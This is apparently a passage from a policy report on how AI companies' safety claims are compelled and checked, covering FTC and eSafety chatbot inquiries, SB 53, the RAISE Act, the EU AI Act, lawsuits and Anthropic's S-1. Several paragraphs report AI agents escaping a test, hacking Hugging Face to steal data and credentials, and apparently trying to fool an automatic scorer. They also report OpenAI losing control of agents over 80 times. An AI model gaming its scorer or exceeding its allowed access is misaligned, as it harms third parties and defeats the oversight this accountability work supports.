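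A false statement could have more serious consequences once a company reports that it has kept its promise. If it falsely told the White House in January that it had hired an auditor, that might be a crime, because the exception for Congress in the false-statements law would not apply. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, but Duball noticed that Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

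There is a decent case for pledges, partly because they are quick. The six companies signed theirs less than three months after the breach, while Trump opposes new federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse. Companies can also try different methods before one becomes law, and Wang and colleagues add that a voluntary approach lets them pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but argues that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

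A joint pledge may also make it easier for companies to be cautious. A company that pauses a test for every serious alert might lose a few weeks to a rival that doesn't, and it will worry less about this if the rival has promised to pause too. But this works only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping their word. If the auditors' findings stay private, each company has to either trust its competitors or assume they are cheating.

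Critics think pledges take the place of stronger measures. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm from AI was through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can make a company appear to be acting when it has changed nothing.

The record since 2023 supports some of this criticism. The companies left the least public evidence of their work on weight security, which is expensive and hidden from outsiders. Even where the companies scored well, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed the companies' behavior. They recommend that signatories publish a report within six months on what they did about each promise.

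Without such reports, the obvious way to find out is to send a letter, as Warner did to the signatories of the Munich accord. A senator could write to all six companies in January and ask who the auditor is, which records it can see, whether it may publish its findings and who can dismiss it. Asking them all the same questions would be fair because they made the same promises, and each could still explain its own circumstances. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, might reasonably have a much smaller audit than OpenAI.

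## Answers compelled by regulators in the United States and Australia

The White House pledges were voluntary, and most of the senators who wrote to the companies could not require a reply, but some regulators can. In the autumn of 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, separately ordered companies to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots, which are AI programs that people talk to as friends, partners or fictional characters. Character.AI received both orders and a letter from Senators Cassidy and Hawley in just over five weeks. Only its answers to the Australian regulator are known to be public, and only in summary.

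### What the FTC can order

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the 1914 law that created the agency, lets the FTC order a company to file a "special report" answering specific questions about almost any part of its business, conduct and management. Banks and a few other kinds of company are exempt. The FTC doesn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law. When the FTC (2025) announced its chatbot orders, it described section 6(b) as a power to run wide-ranging studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose".

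A company that still hasn't filed its special report 30 days after the FTC notifies it of the default owes a daily penalty, which Congress set at $100 and inflation adjustments have raised to several hundred dollars. A large AI company could pay that indefinitely, but the government can also ask a federal court to order it to comply, and defying the order would be contempt. Lying is riskier than not filing, because anyone who wilfully makes a false statement in a special report can go to prison for up to three years, and the general false-statements law also applies.

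The FTC can publish what it learns, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It told the chatbot companies that it would report such information only "on an aggregate or anonymous basis". If a company marks its submission confidential, the FTC generally has to give the company ten days' notice before disclosing the submission.

Congress is an exception, because Section 21 of the same act lets the FTC give confidential material to a congressional committee as long as it notifies the company. A committee chair who got a vague reply from a chatbot company could therefore ask the FTC for the company's sworn answer. It is unclear whether any chair has tried this.

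### The chatbot orders of September 2025

The FTC sent its orders on 10 September 2025 to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. All three commissioners voted for the orders. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* cited media reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately checking for harm to children.

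The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* contains 23 numbered demands, most of them in several parts. Companies had 45 days to respond, and most of the demands cover the period since January 2022. An official who prepared or supervised the report has to swear to it. Some of the demands are much more searching than anything in the senators' letters:

- **Age checks.** The FTC wanted every method the company used or had considered for checking ages, its reasons for rejecting any of them, and the results of its tests. It also asked what the company does when a user's messages suggest that the user is a child.
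- **Sexual content.** Companies had to explain how they decided whether to allow sexual conversations, and provide data on how common these were in each age group.
- **Release decisions.** For each assessment of a product's harms, the FTC asked which harms the company had looked for, what thresholds it had used, and the job title of whoever approved the release.
- **Complaints.** The FTC asked for monthly totals by topic and age group, copies of the complaints with identities removed, and documents about concerns that employees had raised.

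The FTC made it harder for companies to give a flattering answer by asking what they had considered and rejected. A company that describes its safeguards to a senator will list the ones it has. It is unlikely to volunteer that it tested a stronger age check and dropped it because too many users left. The last of the 23 demands is also clever, because it covers every document the company relied on to write its answers. FTC staff could compare the answers with the notes behind them.

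The FTC also demanded a lot of data. One demand, for the number of users and how long they spend chatting, comes to about 21 figures a month for each product. Companies had to give these for all users and for each age group. With four groups (under 13, 13 to 17, 18 to 24, and 25 or older), that makes about 105 figures a month, or about 4,830 for a product offered continuously from January 2022 to October 2025. By comparison, Senators Gillibrand and Kelly asked for 42 figures in their question about users' ages.

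However, the published order shows only what the FTC first asked for. The FTC invited companies to discuss narrowing the demands, and outsiders don't know how much it agreed to drop. In its covering letter, the FTC (2025) also asked companies to call by 25 September about the timing and format of their submissions. Companies could withhold legally privileged material if they listed each item and explained why.

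### No findings by December 2026

A search of news coverage found no published findings from the chatbot study by December 2026, almost fifteen months after the orders. Since submissions are confidential, the companies may well have filed their reports on time.

The delay is not unusual for an FTC study. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published a staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, about a year after sending the orders for that study. Its study of social media and video streaming took nearly four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. If the chatbot study takes as long, its report could appear in 2029, when children who were 13 at the time of the chatbot orders would be almost adults.

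The chatbot study is separate from the FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A spokesperson confirmed that investigation but gave no details, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*.

### Australia's notices

Australia's Online Safety Act allows the eSafety Commissioner to order online services to report on how they meet the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, a list of reasonable steps for keeping users safe. The Commissioner can order a single report or, under section 49(2), repeated reports. Companies are not legally required to meet the expectations, but they are required to respond to an order to report.

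The Australian penalty is much larger than the American one. Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety* reports a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day for the four companion chatbot companies that received notices in October 2025.

eSafety has punished a poor answer before. In October 2023 it fined X, formerly Twitter, about A$600,000, less than one day at that maximum. The headline in iTnews attributed the fine to gaps in X's work against child abuse. But eSafety imposed it because X had left some questions blank and answered others incompletely or inaccurately. Google got a formal warning at the same time for giving generic answers to specific questions. X refused to pay and argued that eSafety had sent the notice to Twitter, a company that no longer existed. A federal court rejected that argument a year later.

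Many of the replies that American senators received could have broken the Australian rule under which Google was warned, because a general description of a company's commitment to safety is a generic answer.

### What the four chatbot companies answered

eSafety sent the notices on 16 October 2025 to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, which runs Nomi. It asked about July to September 2025 and published a summary in March 2026, five months after the notices. The company figures here come from that summary, eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, and the usage figures from a survey of 1,950 Australian children that it cites.

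| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Staff for trust and safety, including moderators | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Action against users under its minimum age | Ban or suspension | None | Ban or suspension | Ban or suspension |
| Models with checks on users' messages about self-harm | All | 33%, with no checks on another 22% | None | 50% |
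| Users' reports about self-harm that it upheld, worldwide | 642 | 28 | No rule against it | 2 |

None of the four companies had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or on users to give their real age. Nomi had seven employees and told eSafety that they spent some time on safety, though none of them worked on it exclusively.

Some of the answers are so embarrassing that the companies probably wouldn't have volunteered them. Nomi suspended users for seven days when they repeatedly tried to generate child sexual abuse material. Chub AI told eSafety that it had blocked all explicit companions in Australia from July 2025. But Australians who searched for some of them got a message advising them to use a VPN, which gets around the block by hiding a user's location.

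eSafety also asked for the error rate of each tool that companies used to detect harmful content. Chub AI didn't have any. Nomi had stopped recording them for some tools and didn't know them for others. Chai rated its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Character.AI replied that its methods didn't translate into an error rate, although it measured its tools in other ways. A filter with an unknown error rate might miss one dangerous message in a hundred or half of them. These were useful answers because they showed that some companies had installed safeguards without keeping track of how well they worked.

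The percentages are shares of a company's AI models, and one model may handle far more conversations than another. If a company checked users' messages on five of its six models, but 90 per cent of conversations went through the sixth, it could truthfully report checks on 83 per cent of its models while checking only a tenth of its conversations. The models that Nomi did not check for messages about self-harm included its proprietary model.

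eSafety's summary also contains contradictory figures. In one place it gives 17 per cent as the share of Nomi's models whose replies the company did not check for self-harm. In another, 17 per cent is the share it *did* check, which leaves 83 per cent unchecked. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way, so someone probably swapped the checked and unchecked shares in one of the two places.

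The findings on Chai have a similar problem. eSafety's main findings list Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help when they detected messages about self-harm. Yet Chai told eSafety that it switched such conversations to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation". eSafety may have decided that this wasn't a proper referral, but it didn't explain. Readers can't settle either point because eSafety published a summary instead of the companies' full answers.

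### Did the notices change anything?

In its press release, eSafety welcomed several changes companies had made since receiving the notices, but the dates make it hard to attribute much of this change to the notices.

- Chub AI withdrew from Australia. But according to eSafety's own summary it did so on 1 October, fifteen days *before* the notices. Earlier contact with eSafety may have influenced it, but the notice itself can't have.
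- Character.AI introduced age checks for Australians in early 2026 and removed its chat feature for under-18s. It had already announced that change in October 2025, when it was under pressure in the United States.
- Chai ended free access in Australia by 8 March 2026, one day before most of the country's new codes on age-restricted material took effect. A subscription may put off some children, but it isn't an age check.
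- Nomi promised further age checks.

The codes are a more obvious reason for some of these changes. Unlike the expectations, they are enforceable, and a company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

### A senator's question beside a regulator's

Gillibrand and Kelly's July 2026 letter was about older users, but it overlaps with both regulators' questions about age. Character.AI was among the recipients of the letter and both sets of questions.

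| | Gillibrand and Kelly | FTC | eSafety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, in brief | Does the company track users' ages? If so, how many are in each of seven age groups? | Which age checks has the company used, considered or rejected, and how did it test them? | Did the company have age checks on 30 September 2025, and what did it do about under-age users? |
| If the company lacks the information | It can answer "no" and stop | It must give what it has and explain the gaps | It risks a penalty for an incomplete answer |
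| Public answer | Unknown | None found | Summary with named companies |

The FTC's question is the most thorough of the three. eSafety's is the simplest to answer clearly, because the answer depends only on whether a company had an age check on 30 September. Answers to the senators' question would show how many older people use a chatbot, but a company could answer fully without revealing whether it tries to confirm their ages.

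Without answers to the senators' questions, the nearest comparison is with the replies to Senator Warner's 2024 election letter, in which Google, Meta and four other large companies gave no count of the deceptive content they had found. eSafety got counts of upheld complaints from four much smaller companies. Legal compulsion probably helped eSafety, but so did asking for those numbers, which Warner hadn't done.

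eSafety also got plainer refusals. The platforms had avoided a yes or no when Warner asked about a shared database, but when eSafety asked about sentiment analysis, which tries to detect a user's mood from the text, all four companies reported that they didn't use it. Chai added that it considered the technique unsuitable for fiction. One can disagree with Chai, but at least its position is clear.

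Some of the Australian answers are specific enough to test. Character.AI wrote that it directs users to help when their messages match a list of terms about suicide or self-harm. A researcher could send a range of messages on these subjects and record which ones bring up a helpline.

### The limits of compulsion

A compelled answer is still the company's own account. eSafety ran no technical tests to verify what the four companies wrote, and its report doesn't assess how well their tools work. The threat of a penalty discourages lying, but it doesn't help if nobody checks the answers, or if the company is mistaken about its own product. A small company that doesn't measure its filters, for example, may believe they work.

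Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, argued in November 2026 that companies' policies and assurances cannot show whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*. She wants regulators to have the skills and legal powers to examine companies' systems directly.

Confidentiality limits the two regulators' reports in different ways. If the FTC reports, without naming companies, that some of its seven recipients don't test for self-harm, parents won't know which chatbots to avoid. eSafety names the companies, which is more useful, but it withholds some details and gives shares of models instead of numbers.

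Regulators also choose which companies to question. In eSafety's survey, 79 per cent of children had used an AI companion or a general assistant, but only 8 per cent had used a companion. More than half of the children who had used either kind did so for things like advice or talking about their feelings. eSafety sent notices only to companion services, including two that fewer than 1 per cent of children had ever used. That choice is defensible because companion services may be riskier for each child who uses them, but the answers provide no information about the assistants that most children use. The FTC's broader definition of a companion, which Gillibrand and Kelly borrowed, covers both kinds of product.

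Political priorities can shift too. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson called protecting children online "a top priority for the Trump-Vance FTC" and said encouraging innovation was another. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the agency was asking for comments on a proposed policy about chatbots' alleged political bias, though an agency can work on both subjects at once. A senator could publish a company's reply the day it arrives, but can't order the commissioners to finish the chatbot study if it seems to be taking too long.

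Even a good answer can be useless if it is published too late. eSafety published its findings within months, but by then Character.AI had removed the under-18 chats they described. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports, citing a bankruptcy filing, that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. If the sale goes through, the FTC's study may describe promises made by a previous owner.

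Repeated notices help with this, because a company has to report again after it changes something. eSafety already uses them for large platforms, and The Nightly's *Australia’s internet watchdog finds tech giants still failing to protect kids* reported some improvements and persistent gaps. But Inman Grant called compelled transparency "a very labour-intensive process" in iTnews' 2023 article *Transparency is uncomfortable for big tech companies*. The chatbot companies got one-off notices, which don't oblige them to tell eSafety if they later weaken a filter or dismiss their moderators.

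The Australian system is about to change because Parliament passed a new online safety law in November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). According to the law firm Mallesons, the government's September draft would replace the non-binding expectations with a legal duty, add transparency reports and raise the maximum penalty to A$109 million.

The new law may also make it easier to check companies' answers. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report on the bill has sections on researchers' access to data and on "sock puppet identities", or fake accounts. A tester could use a fake account to pose as a 14-year-old, write about self-harm and see whether the chatbot offers a helpline.

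## Laws that require safety disclosures and punish false ones

The FTC and eSafety had to choose which companies to question. A disclosure law requires every company that meets its definition to publish or report safety information without being asked. The European Union's law began to apply to AI models in August 2025, California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Older laws against deceiving customers and investors can also penalize false safety claims.

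### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

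The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Much of what senators asked about in 2025 and 2026, such as teenagers' safety and scams against older people, therefore falls outside this definition.

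A large developer has to publish two kinds of document:

- **A safety framework.** It describes how the company sets danger thresholds, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company has to follow its framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
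- **A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model.** It summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The company can include all this in a model card, but has to publish it no later than the model's release.

Smaller frontier developers only have to report basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

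The deadline would have mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released 22 days before publishing the model's first card. Under SB 53, making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so calling the release "experimental" would probably not have helped Google. The law would have done less about the complaint that Google hadn't named its outside testers, because it requires a company to summarise how far outsiders were involved but not to give names or dates.

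Companies can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if disclosed. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as that is safe, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who obtains that version later can check whether the redactions were justified.

Some of the most useful information never becomes public. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can't get these reports under the state's records law. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report on the incidents,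 without identifying the companies.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but unreasonable statement isn't protected.

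As worded, the ban covers statements outside the documents that the law requires, including interviews, blog posts and replies to a US senator who writes alone. The federal false-statements law very probably does not cover such replies. If OpenAI had sent its 2024 letter in 2026, California could have argued that the letter's statements about computing power for safety described how the company manages catastrophic risk. It would have been much harder to argue this about the letter's assurances on share sales. A company might object that the US Constitution protects what it writes to legislators, and no court appears to have decided whether it does in this context.

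Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which the smallest company in the "large" category would earn in about 18 hours. The same cap applies to companies that miss a required report or fail to follow their own framework.

Earlier versions of SB 53 were stronger. A California Assembly committee analysis lists late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a requirement for annual outside audits, starting in 2030, to check whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The final law has no such requirement. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that California trusts companies to design their safeguards while it "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". The statute fits the second half of that description less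 well, because it gives no official a right to test a model or inspect a company's logs, although the Attorney General can still use a general power to subpoena records.

Employees may be the best check on false statements. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff who deal with the risk of critical incidents for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally show the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

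These protections cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the problem. They don't cover reports to outside evaluators, so they wouldn't cover Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR. Legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's protections.

### A complaint about a framework and a breach below the threshold

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as "high" risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring, at that level, extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

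OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. It admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" and pointed to the model's safety report, where it had explained what it meant. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but an unclear rule hardly restrains a company that can wait until the day it releases a model to explain it. The Midas Project sensibly argued that OpenAI should have clarified the text before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 appears to be public.

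The Hugging Face breach exposed a bigger gap. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the breach did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Most of its categories require death, injury or losses large enough to count as catastrophic, whereas the agents stole data and credentials. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents escaping a test and hacking another company arguably met that standard, though METR's finding that they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer counts against this.

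Late changes to the bill limited several categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The state will therefore receive fewer trivial reports, but officials may not hear about near misses. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that choosing the narrower bill over an earlier draft had been a mistake.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

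From 1 January 2027, frontier developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The largest will also have to follow the frameworks they publish. When Hochul announced the agreement in December, her office said companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It said they could be fined up to $1 million for a first missing report or false statement, and up to $3 million for later violations.

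New York's most important addition may be the power to write detailed rules. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that this power goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office could perhaps specify what a summary of test results must contain, which each company decides for itself in California. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

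### The European Union's power to ask

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also give information to businesses that build on their models and publish a summary of the training data. The public has no right to the technical documentation.

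Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. Providers have to test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission can also write to a provider to demand documents or information under Article 91. It must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they write. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

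The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so it can fine a company for a careless answer as well as a lie.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the Act did not change these dates.

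No formal Article 91 request to an AI developer appears to be publicly known. The Commission can send one without announcing it, and confidentiality rules protect the answers, so it may already be using the power.

### What companies told customers

State laws on deceptive business practices cover claims about safety as well as price or quality. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's Attorney General accused them of suppressing internal warnings and deceiving users about ChatGPT's dangers. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office relies on the state's deceptive-practices law and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, a risk that a senator's letter does not create by itself.

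Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". A court could check whether the protections exist and when OpenAI introduced them, but "industry-leading" is closer to the general praise that courts tend to treat as sales talk.

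California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November with a suit over the Hugging Face breach. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson said in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

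The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large when there are many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, under this law and a related one on false advertising. That was $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. A company that repeats a misleading sentence to many customers could therefore owe far more than the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53.

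Bonta's investigation also produced a total much like the one Representative Greg Casar had requested but not received. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the incidents may have been minor. Still, if Bonta is right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of them.

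Even the subpoenas didn't get Bonta everything. The California Attorney General's Office says in its complaint that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, but the response the state describes closely resembles the reply Casar got.

Consumer law may not cover a company's private letter to a senator, because the letter is not an advertisement. If the company repeats the letter's assurance on its website, customers can rely on it and a state can sue. The letter could then become evidence of what the company knew.

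### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that want to sell shares to the public file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy those shares can sue over a materially false statement or misleading omission in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too, unless they investigated properly. This liability starts when the registration takes effect, so a company can correct its draft before then.

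Anthropic disclosed in its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026 that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. Anthropic said it based its conclusion on its expectations for future models and "our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

The explanation is less clear than the admission, because a company normally learns its rate of progress by observing it. Five days earlier METR, which had seen internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. This doesn't prove the S-1 wrong,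 because METR's estimate is uncertain and its measure may differ from Anthropic's threshold. But an investor's lawyer would ask what Anthropic had observed by 10 November.

The law often gives special protection to public companies' forecasts, but not to those made in an initial public offering. Anthropic therefore had good reason to choose its words carefully. The same sentence describes how Anthropic applies its safety framework, so SB 53's ban on misleading statements could also cover it.

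### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how closely an official could examine a company's claims.

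A company might assure the regulator that its staff pause a test if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes, as OpenAI said it expected after the breach.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Evaluators could test the company's model, but a model test would not show how quickly its staff react to an alert.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Officials could ask for the alert logs and withhold approval until they saw them. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, so a check before release might have come too late.
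- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could look at the logs during a test, including a test of an unreleased model. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to let officials check companies' written assurances, provided the final text gave evaluators access to records and staff as well as models.

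Senate leaders discussed a similar power in September. They considered a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The audits are important because a company asked only for proof could send its safety framework and a letter of assurance. It was also unclear what would count as "reasonable", which would encourage companies to submit vague proof.

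Part of the measure under negotiation would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Those laws could have included SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. The three proposals from December would not override stronger state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations had urged the Senate to keep state powers and make independent audits mandatory. President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, so any of these measures would struggle to become law.

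### Does liability make answers vaguer?

Supporters of liability argue that companies are more truthful when they can be penalized for lying. But liability might also lead their lawyers to remove from disclosures every fact that could turn out to be wrong. Both effects are plausible, and a court case about computer security shows how the second can arise.

SolarWinds, a software company, suffered a major hack that came to light in 2020, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later sued it for misleading investors. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed fraud claims to go ahead over a statement on the company's website that described its passwords and access controls in detail. The judge dismissed the claims over press releases, blog posts and podcasts, largely because their praise of the company's security was too general. The commission dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. A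 lawyer who read the 2024 ruling could reasonably advise a client to keep its public statements about security general.

Research on shareholder lawsuits suggests that the threat of a suit may encourage companies to disclose information, while being sued may discourage them. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies sued by investors over their disclosures tended to give less information afterwards. *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* (Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues, 2019) examined a 2010 Supreme Court ruling that protected foreign companies from many American investor suits, and found that companies volunteered less information once the risk of a lawsuit had fallen. Both studies are about financial information, which investors constantly demand, so they are only a rough guide to safety claims.

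The evidence from AI companies is thin and mixed. Anthropic's S-1 contains a definite admission with a carefully worded explanation, but the company might have announced the same thing even if it had faced no liability. SB 53 makes a safety framework binding, which gives companies a reason to write loose ones. OpenAI wrote the unclear passage in its own framework, then benefited from the ambiguity when the Midas Project complained.

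Much depends on whether a company is free to say nothing, and whether it can get into trouble for leaving things out.

| Law | Does the company have to answer? | Penalty for a false answer? | Penalty for an incomplete one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, on the listed topics | Yes, unless it was made in good faith and reasonable | Only if a required item is missing or the omission misleads |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Yes, once the Commission asks | Yes, if intentional or negligent | Yes, on the same condition |
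| State consumer law | Usually not | Yes, if it misleads customers | Only if the omission misleads |
| Securities Act | Yes, if it wants to sell shares to the public | Yes, if material | Yes, if it omits a required fact or misleads |

Consumer law gives companies the strongest reason to be vague, because they can usually avoid liability by making no specific claim. Article 91 gives them the least reason, because an incomplete answer could lead to a fine. If the Commission asks how many times a company lost control of an agent in 2026, "we take such incidents very seriously" is an incomplete answer.

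SB 53 falls between them. A company can't leave out the results of its risk assessments, but it could try to summarise them in one reassuring sentence. Researchers could check whether companies do this by applying STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, to model cards from before and after January 2026. If the later cards included fewer sample sizes and human comparison scores, the worry about lawyers would look justified. A fair test would also need cards from companies that SB 53 doesn't cover.

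## How a written safeguard claim can be checked

A penalty for false statements does little good unless someone can find out that a statement is false. There are six main ways to check a company's written claim about a safeguard, or at least to make a false claim riskier.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can settle | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | The released model, the requests and the scoring rules | How a product behaves | Unreleased models and staff practices |
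| Inspecting records | Logs, test results and memos | What the company did, when and how often | Anything nobody recorded |
| Interviewing staff | Employees who can speak freely | Whether staff know and follow a rule, and why they made a decision | Exact quantities, and problems the staff haven't noticed |
| An audit | Records, staff and a written standard | Whether the company meets the standard | Faults in the standard itself |
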